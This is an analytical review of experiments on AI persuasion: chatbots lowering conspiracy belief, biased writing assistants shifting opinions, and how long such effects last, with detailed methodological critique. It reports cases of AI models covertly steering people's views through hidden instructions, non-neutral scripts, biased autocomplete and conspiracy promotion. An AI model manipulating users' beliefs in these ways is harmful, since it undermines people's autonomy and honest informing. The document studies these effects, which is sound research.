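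The three conspiracy groups can be compared with one another because people were assigned to them at random, so regression to the mean should affect all three alike. *Regression results from Figure 1*, another of the appendices, covers 1,236 people. Its results, converted to a 100-point scale, show that belief fell about a quarter of a point more after the chatbot than after listing reasons, give or take roughly 3 points. So a questioning chatbot adds little to the effect of listing reasons in a text box, though this comparison doesn't show how large that effect is.

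Belief in the theory fell about 2.6 points more on a 100-point scale after people listed reservations than after they listed reasons. The direction fits self-persuasion, since people who list reservations are writing against the theory. The difference could easily be due to chance. It could also come from the wording, because the prompt in *Respondent instructions/prompts for each condition* asked people which reservations were "preventing you from fully endorsing it", which assumed they had some.

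The chatbot, Chip, was also less neutral than participants were told. Before the study, they read that it would only ask questions and would not state facts or opinions. But its script, which Meyer and colleagues reproduce in *Instructions to “street epistemologist” chatbot*, instructed it to guide people gently toward contradictions in their beliefs, challenge their assumptions, and end with a summary that highlighted where they had shown willingness to reconsider. Participants approved or corrected this summary, then returned to the survey to rate the theory again. A person who has just agreed that she is willing to reconsider might well lower her rating to match. If so, the effect was small, since Chip and the text box produced similar results.

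The falls in this experiment are also small compared with those in the conspiracy debunking experiments. A fall of four points out of 100 is well short of the 10.9 points Costello and colleagues found when their model could use evidence freely, and close to the 3.8 points they found when they barred it from using evidence. The scales, samples and ways of choosing a theory all differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, reflection without counterevidence has not yet produced a fall close to the size that needs explaining.

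### When the writing is the interaction

When a person writes with an AI assistant, the change in their beliefs can't meaningfully be divided between the conversation and the writing task, because the person and the model produce one text together. Experiments with writing assistants are useful here because they include comparison groups that the chatbot experiments lack.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote at least five sentences unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. For some of them, hidden instructions made the underlying model, GPT-3, produce arguments that social media is good for society, and for others, arguments that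 it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or ignore it.

The suggestions affected participants' posts more than their opinions in a later survey. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the unfavourable assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In the survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction.

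The control group also wrote a post, so these shifts exclude any effect of writing about social media by itself. This is the right comparison for judging the assistant, but it doesn't show whether unaided writing changes opinions, because no one took the survey without writing first.

Jakesch and colleagues took no rating beforehand, in case people felt committed to their first answer. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought before taking part. Even these recollections leaned toward the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. People had either misremembered their earlier opinion or adjusted it to fit the new one, so a researcher who skips the first rating can't safely replace it by asking later.

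The writers may have persuaded themselves, or they may just have read some good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues think that arguments can't be the full explanation. If the suggestions had convinced people gradually, the posts should have become more slanted as they went on, but they were slanted from the first sentence. This shows that the assistant affected what people wrote straight away, but it is weak evidence of how their own opinions changed. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that the influence was strongest among people who accepted many suggestions, but those people were more likely to have agreed with the assistant already.

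A better test gives some people the same arguments to read without the writing assistant. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues (2026) did this in later work with more than 2,500 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people wrote short essays on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, either unaided or with biased suggestions. Those who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't, or about an eighth of the scale's range. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had a stronger effect than pre-written arguments. The researchers think this is because users in effect write the biased viewpoint themselves.

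This is the best evidence so far that a task can make the arguments it contains more persuasive. In an earlier experiment by Altay and colleagues (2022), by contrast, a chatbot defending genetically modified food was no more persuasive than a plain list of its arguments. One possible reason for the difference is that composing a text requires more of a person than chatting does. Another is that people skim a list but find it hard to ignore a sentence that appears where they were about to type.

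Science News reports that opinions shifted even among participants who accepted none of the AI's suggestions, which self-persuasion does not easily explain, since these participants never wrote the AI's words. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such tools, found that writers stopped searching their own memories for ideas and began evaluating and elaborating on the AI's, which may explain the shift. Someone who rejects every suggestion about the death penalty has still spent ten minutes thinking about the AI's points instead of her own. If so, the assistant influences people partly by displacing their own thoughts. This would also weaken Tesser's mere thought effect, because people would no longer be left alone with thoughts that fit their existing views.

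We can't assume these results apply equally to conspiracy beliefs. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic people were unlikely to have entrenched views on, and self-perception should matter most for people who haven't made up their minds. Participants in the conspiracy experiments started with an average belief rating above 80 out of 100. What they typed in reply to the chatbot probably mattered less too, since a single message from the model, with no chance to reply, had most of the full conversation's effect.

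### Conceding the evidence but keeping the theory

The wording of the focal statement could also exaggerate the change, apart from any effect of reflection. When the statement includes the participant's own evidence, she may lower her rating because she has given up that evidence while still believing the theory, which Costello and colleagues call a narrow concession.

Take the statement "several people plotted Kennedy's death, as the number of gunshots shows". Read strictly, it is true only if there was a plot and the gunshots show it. Her confidence in the whole statement is therefore

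P(whole statement) = P(plot) × P(gunshots show it, given a plot)

If she thinks there is an 85% chance of a plot and, assuming there was one, is 95% sure about the gunshots, she should rate the statement at about 81. Suppose the chatbot then shows her that witnesses disagreed about the number of shots, and her 95% drops to 80%. Her rating should fall to 68. This 13-point drop is about as large as those in the published experiments, but her belief in the plot has not changed.

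A control conversation doesn't help distinguish a narrow concession from a real change of mind. Control participants who chat about firefighters learn nothing about gunshots, so they have no reason to lower their ratings, and subtracting their change leaves the whole 13 points in the treatment effect. Showing that facts matter more than rapport wouldn't help either. Winning a concession about gunshots requires facts about gunshots, so the weak result for conversations without evidence is equally consistent with both explanations.

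If the gunshots were one of the believer's reasons for thinking there was a plot, losing them should make the plot itself seem less likely to her, but the objection oddly assumes that it doesn't. A probability of 0.85 is odds of about 5.7 to 1. Suppose she had thought the gunshots tripled the odds of a plot, and she now gives them no weight at all. Her odds should drop to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 0.65. Her belief in the plot would then have fallen by 20 points, and a large fall in the focal rating would be real.

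So the narrow concession is possible only if people's belief doesn't really depend on the evidence they state. Perhaps they have plenty of other evidence, or they came to believe the theory for other reasons and found the evidence about the gunshots later. We would expect the second if conspiracy theories mainly serve psychological needs, as Robbie Sutton and others argue. Someone who thinks believers follow evidence has less reason to worry about how the statement is worded.

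The surrounding tasks cannot have produced all of the published change, because the first 2024 study still found a 12-point effect on sentences that the researchers had written before anyone cited any evidence. In the 2026 experiments, one group rated a focal statement that left out participants' evidence, and another gave its first rating before the elaboration task. Neither change detectably reduced the fall in belief.

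## The view that a rating taken straight after the conversation overstates the change

A person can change her mind and later change it back. On this view, a participant who lowers her rating from 80 to 66 for the claim that a plot killed Kennedy has become less sure, and the chatbot may well have caused most of the drop, but the 14 points overstate its influence. She gives the second rating minutes after reading the arguments, when they are freshest in her mind and nobody has had a chance to answer them.

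Most worries about persuasive AI concern what people do later, such as how they vote in November or whether they turn up for a vaccination next month. For those purposes, the useful quantity is the treatment effect at the time of the decision. If E(0) is the effect right after the conversation and E(t) is the effect after a delay t, then retention is

R(t) = E(t) / E(0)

The change measured straight after the conversation and the change measured at follow-up are both treatment effects, so the follow-up needs controls as much as the first session does. Both should also be measured in the same people, or differences between the people who answer each time will look like changes in belief.

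For other purposes, the immediate rating is the right one. Someone who signs a petition in the chat window does so before any change in belief has had time to fade. A psychologist who asks whether evidence can change a conspiracy belief at all can use the immediate rating to answer that question, even if the change doesn't last.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known follow-up counts against this view. In their first 2024 study, Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate the focal statement again ten days and two months after the conversation. Average belief differed from the rating taken right after the conversation by about 0.6 points at ten days and 0.03 points at two months. The 95% interval for the two-month difference extended about 2.3 points either way. If the control group's ratings did not change, a loss of 2.3 points would still leave 86% of the original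 16.8-point effect.

The effect also lasted for theories that the AI had not discussed. Right after the chat, ratings of the other listed theories that participants had believed beforehand had fallen about 6.1 points further in the treated group than in the control group. Two months later the difference was 5.3 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 8.4.

Costello and colleagues explain this durability with the elaboration likelihood model, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's theory of persuasion. In this theory, attitude changes last when people weigh arguments (the "central route") and fade when people respond to surface cues, such as an attractive speaker. Costello and colleagues therefore take the lasting change as a sign that participants thought seriously about the AI's arguments. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a rating can also stay the same for other reasons,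 such as a participant remembering her previous answer.

### Policy attitudes after one month and after ten

Changes in attitudes to government policy have faded much more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They gave each person a randomly chosen political issue and measured agreement with a position on it as the average of three items on a 0-to-100 scale. Participants explained their answer in writing. A language model then argued for the position for two to ten turns, and participants answered the same items again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Unlike in the conspiracy experiments, the researchers did not select people who opposed the position the model argued for.

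One month after the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For conversations on ten issues taken from opinion polls, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and for conversations on a much wider range of issues, 42% remained. The researchers describe these changes as durable, but most of the effect had gone within a month. Judging by their comparison with a written message, the immediate effect was about 10 points, so roughly 4 points were left.

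A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), had a much longer follow-up and included human persuaders. Participants rated one of ten British policy positions, then were randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about something neutral. They did not know whether their partner was a person. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to argue by providing information. The AI persuaders wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54.

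In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. From the three experiments on policy attitudes, 2,782 people answered the same items again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they used the statistical models they had registered for the immediate ratings.

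The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but the data don't show that persuasion by an AI lasts better. The AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. If both effects had faded to the same 14%, the lead would have been about 0.8 points, which is inside that interval, so the remaining lead may only reflect the AI's larger initial effect. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Even that surprised them a little, because they had reason to think that long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections, and the elaboration likelihood model would then predict that the AI's effects should fade faster.

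### How fast the effect fades

The simplest assumption is that an effect loses the same fraction of what is left in every month, as a radioactive sample does. Then

E(t) = E(0) × e^(−λt)

where λ is the monthly rate of loss. A fall from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months gives λ = ln(12.9/1.9)/10, or about 0.19. The half-life is ln 2/λ, which is about 3.6 months. At that rate, 83% of the effect should remain after one month. The 2025 experiment found 36% to 42%.

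Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if the true effect at follow-up was only 0.4 points, the bottom of the interval, and everyone answered after five months, the shortest delay, the same formula would predict that about half of the effect remained at one month. Calculating forward from the one-month result doesn't match the follow-up either. If 39% remains after one month and the rate never changes, less than 0.01% remains after ten months, which is about a thousandth of a point.

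A curve that drops quickly and then levels off can fit both results. If 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest fades with a constant half-life, that half-life must be about 17 days for 39% of the effect to remain after a month.

| Share of the immediate effect left | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate, fitted to the ten-month result | 83% | 68% | 15% |
| One rate, fitted to the one-month result | 39% | 15% | under 0.01% |
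| 14% permanent, the rest fading | 39% | 21% | 14% |
| Observed, policy attitudes | 36–42% | no data | 14% |
| Observed, conspiracy beliefs | no data | at least about 86% | no data |

(The first row ends at 15% because it uses the rounded figures of 12.9 and 1.9.)

The change could plausibly fade quickly at first and then slowly, since people forget most things they learn in roughly this way. But the curve has two adjustable numbers and only two observations to match, so it was bound to fit, and nobody has tested it. The observations also come from different experiments. The 2025 figures are for GPT-4o using a mixture of persuasive strategies, while the 2026 figure is for newer models that all argued with information, on issues the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. The 2026 effects may in fact have faded slowly, with 83% remaining after a month. To find out, researchers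 would need to measure beliefs at several delays within one experiment, ideally assigning each participant's delay at random.

If the levelling-off is real, a small part of the effect might last for years. People may also talk with an AI about the same issue many times, so even an effect of 1.9 points from one conversation could matter. Later conversations might add to the first, or they might mostly restore what had faded since. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future work.

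### Two smaller experiments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that strengthened over two weeks. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating and four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

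When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat (a fall of 0.50) and to 6.81 after 14 to 16 days (a fall of 0.67). Ratings of the control scenarios also fell, by 0.03 and then 0.20. Subtracting that drift leaves a fall of 0.47 both times, so the effect persisted without growing. When the chatbot argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but only 26 people contributed to this comparison and the later increase was far from significant.

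Regression to the mean is a bigger worry, since the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale. The control scenarios can't reveal it when taken together, because they include both high and low first ratings, which would move in opposite directions and cancel out. The average first rating was about 6.1. If two ratings of the same scenario correlate at 0.8 (a guess), regression alone would raise the low ratings by about 0.6 and lower the high ones by about 0.3, or roughly half of each immediate change. Ratings made two weeks apart usually correlate less than ratings made minutes apart, so regression would also make the effect appear to grow over time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The simplest check would be to split the control scenarios by first rating in the same way and see how far each group moved.

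The longest series of follow-ups comes from *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. In the study, 632 Americans rated their attitude to a legal market in kidneys on a nine-point scale. Some then spent about four minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that argued for such a market, while controls wrote a paragraph about their own view. Everyone rated the idea again that day, and the thesis reports follow-ups after one, seven and eighteen weeks.

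After eighteen weeks, the average in the chatbot groups was still significantly above its starting point, at 4.27 compared with 3.95. Sheen presents this as lasting attitude change, but it is a pre-post change, and the difference from the control group was significant only on the day of the conversation and one week later. At eighteen weeks, that difference was 0.36 scale points, with an interval, calculated from the published test, of about −0.1 to 0.85. The chatbot groups had moved by only about 0.57 points on the first day, so the data are compatible with an effect that had disappeared and with one that had grown by half. In a second experiment, with GPT-4o, the difference from controls was significant on the day but not one week later.

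### What else happens between the two ratings

Far more people miss a follow-up survey than leave in the middle of a session, so differences between people who drop out and people who stay affect follow-up ratings more than ratings taken straight after the conversation.

| Experiment | Delay | People who answered again | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first 2024 study | 10 days | 631 (dropout about 16%) | No detectable loss |
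| The same | 2 months | 529 of 774 (68%) | No detectable loss |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | Not given in the main text | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 2,782 of 4,055 (69%) | 14% for AI, 5% for humans |
| Teng and colleagues | 14–16 days | 47 of 53 (89%) | About all, for leniency |
| Sheen, first experiment | 1, 7 and 18 weeks | 499, 449 and 350 of 632 (79%, 71%, 55%) | Too imprecise to tell |

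In the conspiracy study, dropout at two months was almost the same in both groups, at 32% and 31%. Among treated participants, those who returned had started with the same average belief as those who didn't. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of people had changed their beliefs equally. Costello and colleagues also recalculated the effect as if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone all the way back to their first ratings, and still found 12.7 points. But they put the missing share at 14%, which is closer to the dropout at ten days than at two months. If about a third were missing and had all gone back to their first ratings, an effect of 16.8 points among those who returned would average about 11.5 points for everyone. Selective return could therefore hide a fair amount of fading, though not as much as occurred with policy attitudes, unless the missing people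 had ended up more convinced of the conspiracy theory than they began.

In the 2026 policy experiments, return rates for the follow-up did not differ between people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human. The AI's immediate effect was about 12.9 points both in the full sample and among those who returned, so the returners had not been unusually easy or hard to persuade. If everyone who did not return had lost the whole effect, the average effect at follow-up would be 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

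Participants may also remember their earlier answers. Someone who recalls putting the slider near 60 may put it there again to be consistent, whatever they now think. This would make the change look more lasting than it is, especially when the delay is short and the statement is memorable. A sentence summarizing a participant's own theory is more memorable than three items about a policy that someone else chose. In the conspiracy study, the ten-day survey also gave participants practice at repeating their new answer before the two-month survey. But remembering earlier ratings seems a poor explanation for the lasting effect on the other theories, because participants would have had to remember a whole list of ratings for two months.

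Events between the conversation and the follow-up usually affect both groups, so comparing treated participants with controls removes any shift they share. But the difference between the groups doesn't show which one moved. Suppose a chatbot raises treated participants' support for a housing policy from 50 to 60, and a public campaign later raises controls' support from 50 to 60 as well. The treatment effect is now zero, even though the treated participants are still at 60. A treatment effect can therefore fade because treated participants return to their old views or because controls move toward the new one.

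The researchers themselves caused some of the intervening events. In the 2025 experiments, participants were debriefed after giving their second rating. Debriefs normally explain what a study was about, and someone who learns that the AI was instructed to persuade her might disregard what it told her. If so, part of the first month's loss happened within a few minutes and would not have happened to someone who used the same chatbot outside an experiment. In the 2026 experiments, some people discussed the same issue in more than one study. Someone who had the neutral chat in one study could have heard the arguments in the next, which would raise the control group's later ratings and make the original effect look smaller. Neither possibility is likely to account for a loss of 11 points out of 13, but both could make the measured decline steeper.

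### Why conspiracy beliefs may have held better

Only one conspiracy experiment here had a follow-up, so another experiment with a follow-up might not show the same contrast with policy attitudes. If the contrast is real, it could have several causes, but they are all conjecture because nobody has compared the two kinds of belief in one experiment with the same model and the same delays.

On this account, a change in belief is more likely to last if the conversation supplied a fact than if it only shifted the person's attention. A conspiracy theory makes a claim about what happened, and someone who learns that her main piece of evidence was a misquotation has no obvious reason to start believing it again. A view on rent control depends on how much weight a person gives to tenants, landlords, fairness and growth. A chatbot can make her think more about one of these for an afternoon, but her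 usual priorities may have returned by the following week.

The two sorts of belief also differ in how often people hear them debated after the session. Newspapers, parties and friends often argue about immigration and taxes, so a participant soon hears the other side again, but few people will meet a new argument for a Kennedy plot within two months. If this explanation is right, people who spend their evenings on conspiracy forums should relapse faster. Researchers could check this by asking participants about their forum use.

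Tailoring may also help the change last. In the conspiracy experiments, the model answered the participant's own reasons for the belief, and a belief that has lost those reasons may be slow to recover. The 2025 policy experiments provide little support for this idea. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied whether the model had information about the participant, in some cases including the participant's written reasons, and this information added only about 0.4 points to the immediate effect. They did not report whether it made the effect last longer.

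The strength of the original belief seems to predict the opposite of what the studies found. People in the conspiracy study had volunteered their theory and rated it above 80 on average, while people in the policy experiments received an issue they might hardly have thought about. One would expect a committed believer to return to her old position sooner than someone who never had a firm one.

The central route doesn't fully explain which changes last either. The policy conversations were long, full of factual claims and about as demanding as the conspiracy ones, yet most of their effect was gone within a month. It also isn't clear that people need to remember the arguments for a change to last. In Sheen's second experiment, participants who remembered the chat more vividly had changed slightly more after a week (a correlation of 0.12), but how accurately they recalled an argument from it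 was essentially unrelated to how much they had changed (−0.01).

### Whether an effect can grow

An immediate rating could also understate the change. Psychologists call persuasion that increases with time the "sleeper effect". In the usual account, a person hears a good argument along with a reason to dismiss it, such as an untrustworthy source. At first the two cancel out. Later she forgets the source or no longer connects it with the argument, and the argument starts to persuade her.

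Researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate the sleeper effect over the years. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), a meta-analysis, G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it occurs under particular conditions. Persuasion increased over time when both the message and the reason to dismiss it had made a strong first impression. The increase was larger when people learned of that reason after the message, and when they were able and motivated to think about what they had read.

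An AI label might serve as such a reason for people who distrust chatbots. The smaller fall under an AI label in the health experiment leaves some room for a delayed gain. But participants in such experiments generally know from the start that they are talking to an AI, and Kumkale and Albarracín's results suggest that a warning at the start is less favourable to a delayed gain. A debrief at the end fits their conditions better. The rating would then be high after the chat, drop at the debrief and partly recover over the following weeks. A single follow-up at one month could not reveal this pattern.

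The follow-ups contain only one hint of a delayed effect. Teng and colleagues also asked how severely each wrongdoer deserved to be punished. Where the chatbot had argued for strictness, these ratings had risen significantly only at the two-week follow-up. This was one result among many tests, and it came from the comparison with only 26 people. When the researchers combined both directions of persuasion, the effect on punishment had disappeared by two weeks.

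## Does it matter when the first rating is taken and what statement is rated?

The measured fall in belief depends on the first rating as well as the second. It could be larger than the actual fall if participants feel briefly more certain after writing out their evidence, or if the statement they rate includes some of that evidence.

Costello and colleagues tested these possibilities directly with two of the eight groups in the first 2026 experiment. Both groups had the standard persuasive conversation with GPT-4, but the researchers changed how they measured belief.

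| Group | People | First rating | Second rating | Average fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 333 | 80.5 | 69.6 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Belief-First Rating | 137 | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| Abstracted Summary | 164 | about 81.9 | about 68.6 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |

(The second rating in the Belief-First row and both ratings in the last row come from working backwards from other published averages.)

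### Rating the belief before writing out the evidence

In the standard procedure, participants name a theory and say why they find it credible, complete the elaboration task, and then rate a focal statement that is based on both answers.

People in the Belief-First Rating group answered the first question and then rated a statement that GPT-4 had written from that answer alone. They did the elaboration task after this rating, then had the conversation and gave the second rating as usual.

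Their ratings fell by 10.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the Baseline group. After adjusting for the first rating, Costello and colleagues estimated that the fall was 0.8 points smaller than in the Baseline group, with a 95% credible interval from 4.9 points smaller to 3.4 points larger. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies in that range.

If writing out the evidence made people briefly surer, those who rated their belief before writing should have given lower first ratings than the Baseline group. Their ratings were 2.0 points higher, with an interval from 1.0 lower to 5.0 higher. Even if the true difference were 1.0 point lower, this temporary increase in confidence would have added only about 1 point to the Baseline group's fall in belief.

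### What the change of order identifies

Costello and colleagues use this group to check whether the fall in belief depends on when they take the first rating. The same comparison can also be used to estimate how the elaboration task affects a rating, although they don't use it this way.

Suppose a participant would rate her belief at B before the elaboration task. Let e be how far the task has lowered her rating when she finishes writing, and r how much of that drop remains at the end of the session. If the task raises her rating, e and r are negative. As in the earlier example, c is the effect of the conversation alone, and k is the extra effect of having elaborated before it.

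| | Baseline | Belief-First Rating |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | B − e | B |
| Second rating | B − r − c − k | B − r − c − k |
| Fall | c + k + r − e | c + k + r |

Subtracting the Baseline fall from the Belief-First fall leaves e, the immediate effect of the elaboration task. This works whether or not the effect wears off during the chat, because r is the same in both groups. It assumes that rating the belief earlier has no effect on later answers, and that both groups rate equivalent statements.

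The published averages give two estimates of e. The difference between the falls is 10.3 − 10.9 = −0.6 points, which would mean that elaborating slightly raised people's ratings. The difference between the first ratings is 82.5 − 80.5 = 2.0 points, which would mean that elaborating slightly lowered them.

The two estimates would match if the second ratings were equal, as predicted in the table, but the Belief-First group ended about 2.6 points higher. Chance typically produces a gap of about 2.5 points between groups of this size with second ratings this widely spread, so it is enough to explain the mismatch. The estimate from the first ratings is more precise, with a margin of about 3 points either way instead of 4, because the large differences in how people respond to the chatbot don't affect it. Both estimates are compatible with no effect and rule out an average effect of more than about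 5 points in either direction.

If the writing task itself lowered belief ratings, it would inflate the measured fall only in an experiment that took the first rating before the writing and had no control group. If the task lowered ratings by 2 points, it would account for about a fifth of the fall in such an experiment.

The timing of the first rating matters much less when there is a control group, because the treatment effect is essentially the gap between the two groups' second ratings. The 13.2-point effect in the second 2026 experiment therefore can't come from when people gave their first rating. The Belief-First result is more useful for interpreting figures without a control group, such as the 10.9-point Baseline fall.

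Another kind of comparison also suggests that the tasks do little by themselves. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, average belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. A task that only lowered everyone's ratings could not produce both results. If the model was equally persuasive in each direction, the effects common to both groups raised ratings by (13.6 − 12.1)/2, or about 0.8 points. That assumption may be wrong, and there was no control group to test it.

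### Leaving the evidence out of the statement

A control group doesn't help with the other objection, that participants may concede the evidence in the focal statement but keep the theory.

The wording of the two questions makes the objection more plausible. The first question includes a note explaining that it is about "your beliefs about the original theory itself", but the second does not. A participant might therefore rate the plot in general the first time and the exact sentence, including the gunshots, the second time. If the chatbot had changed her mind only about the gunshots, her rating would fall.

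Costello and colleagues normally told GPT-4 not to focus on the evidence when writing the statement. For the Abstracted Summary group, they told it not to mention any specific evidence "unless it is integral to the overarching conspiracy theory", and repeated this in capital letters at the end of the instructions. Our Kennedy believer would then rate "several people plotted Kennedy's death" instead of a sentence that also mentioned the gunshots.

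Ratings in this group fell by 13.3 points, though they should hardly have moved if narrow concessions had produced the whole Baseline fall. After adjustment, the fall was 2.3 points larger than in the Baseline group, with a credible interval from 1.6 points smaller to 6.1 points larger. Among people who started above the midpoint, 19.0% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the Baseline group. People who conceded only a detail would have had little reason to move to the "false" side of a statement that left the detail out.

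The interval also limits how much narrow concessions could have contributed to the Baseline fall. If the abstracted statements contained no evidence, the concessions can plausibly account for at most about 1.6 of the 10.9 points, or 15%. But the standard statements already left out some evidence, and the exception for integral evidence allowed some into the abstracted ones. If the new instructions removed only half of the evidence in the standard statements, the limit would double to about 3 points.

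The model's instructions also named the statement as the theory to argue against, so changing the statement changed the chatbot's target slightly. The chatbot might have argued more broadly against a plot and less about gunshots. This probably made little difference, since the model also received the participant's own reasons and wrote about as much as in the Baseline group (1,229 words per conversation compared with 1,226).

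One of the measures in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, does not use the AI's summary. The experiment recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Participants first rated sentences the researchers had written about these theories. They then described one belief and their evidence for it, and rated that too. Some talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, which argued against the belief. One of the comparison groups talked with the same model about working from home.

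Compared with that control group, the persuasive conversation lowered belief in the participant's own version of the theory by 13.1 points (interval 10.5 to 15.7) and belief in the researchers' sentence by 11.7 points (interval 8.4 to 15.0). Rabb and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis of the researchers' sentence, but it bears on both objections. Participants first rated that sentence before they had written anything about their belief, so it could not contain the evidence they gave later.

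The effect on the researchers' sentence was about nine-tenths as large as the effect on the participant's own statement. The difference could be due to narrow concessions, chance, or a general sentence not quite matching what a particular person believes. For example, someone may decide that one banking family has less power than she thought but barely change her rating of a sentence about "powerful Jewish families". The effect was also smaller on the researchers' sentences in the first 2024 study.

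Rabb and colleagues also ran a follow-up, which adds to the limited evidence on how long these changes last. They estimated that 49% of the effect on the participant's own statement remained about five weeks after the conversation. That share is well below what the first 2024 study found after two months, so changes in conspiracy beliefs may fade more than that study suggested.

### How strong the evidence of no difference is

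Costello and colleagues calculated Bayes factors to judge how strongly the results suggest no difference from Baseline. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict a result. Here, one hypothesis is that the true difference is exactly zero, and the other is that there is some difference, with possible values spread in a bell curve around zero.

For Belief-First Rating, the results were 8.8 times as likely if there was no difference as they were under the other hypothesis. For Abstracted Summary, they were 5.3 times as likely. These ratios are the Bayes factors. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of no difference at about 90% and 84%, respectively.

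However, these figures depend on how large a difference the second hypothesis predicts. The bell curve in the main analysis had a standard deviation of 20 points, so more than half of it lies at differences larger than the entire Baseline fall. Few critics would expect moving one question to have so large an effect, and a small observed difference will count against any hypothesis that predicts a huge one. Costello and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower and wider curves. The first row below is a rough calculation, based on their published intervals, for someone who expects a difference of only a few points.

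| Standard deviation of the expected differences | Bayes factor, Belief-First Rating | Bayes factor, Abstracted Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points (rough calculation) | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 points (main analysis) | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| 40 points | 18.1 | 10.1 |

A Bayes factor near 1 means the results hardly favour either hypothesis. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the timing and the statement don't have large effects, but almost no evidence about whether they have small ones.

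The experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference, leads to the same conclusion. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference from Baseline had to be at least 5.9 points for Belief-First Rating or 6.0 for Abstracted Summary, just over half of the Baseline fall. If moving the first rating changed the fall by 3 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference would require about 1,800 people in the Baseline and Belief-First groups together, instead of the 470 who took part.

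Despite the low power, the Abstracted Summary result is less uncertain than the Belief-First Rating result, because uncertainty also depends on the estimates. If the statement objection were right, the fall should have been smaller in the Abstracted Summary group than in Baseline, but the observed fall was larger. Costello and colleagues estimated a 99.7% probability that this version kept at least three-quarters of the Baseline fall. The probability was 84% for Belief-First Rating, where the observed fall was slightly smaller than Baseline's.

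These shares refer to the pre-post change, since the first 2026 experiment had no control conversation.

### What else differed between the groups

In the Belief-First Rating group, the statement differed as well as the order of steps. Because GPT-4 had only one answer to summarize, its statements averaged 22 words instead of 32 and presumably contained less evidence. People were no more likely to call them inaccurate (3.6% did, compared with 5.6% under the standard procedure). But a statement that makes fewer claims is easier to agree with, so some of the 2-point gap in first ratings may come from the wording. The Abstracted Summary group, which rated its statement at the usual time, also started about 1.4 points above Baseline.

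The changes in timing and wording could also offset each other's effects on the fall. Suppose that elaborating lowers belief by 2 points and that a shorter statement reduces the fall from narrow concessions by 2 points. The Belief-First fall would then equal the Baseline fall, even though both changes mattered. The Abstracted Summary result makes this less likely, since leaving out evidence did not shrink the fall there. Researchers could avoid the problem by having everyone rate a statement based on the first answer alone and varying only the timing of the first rating.

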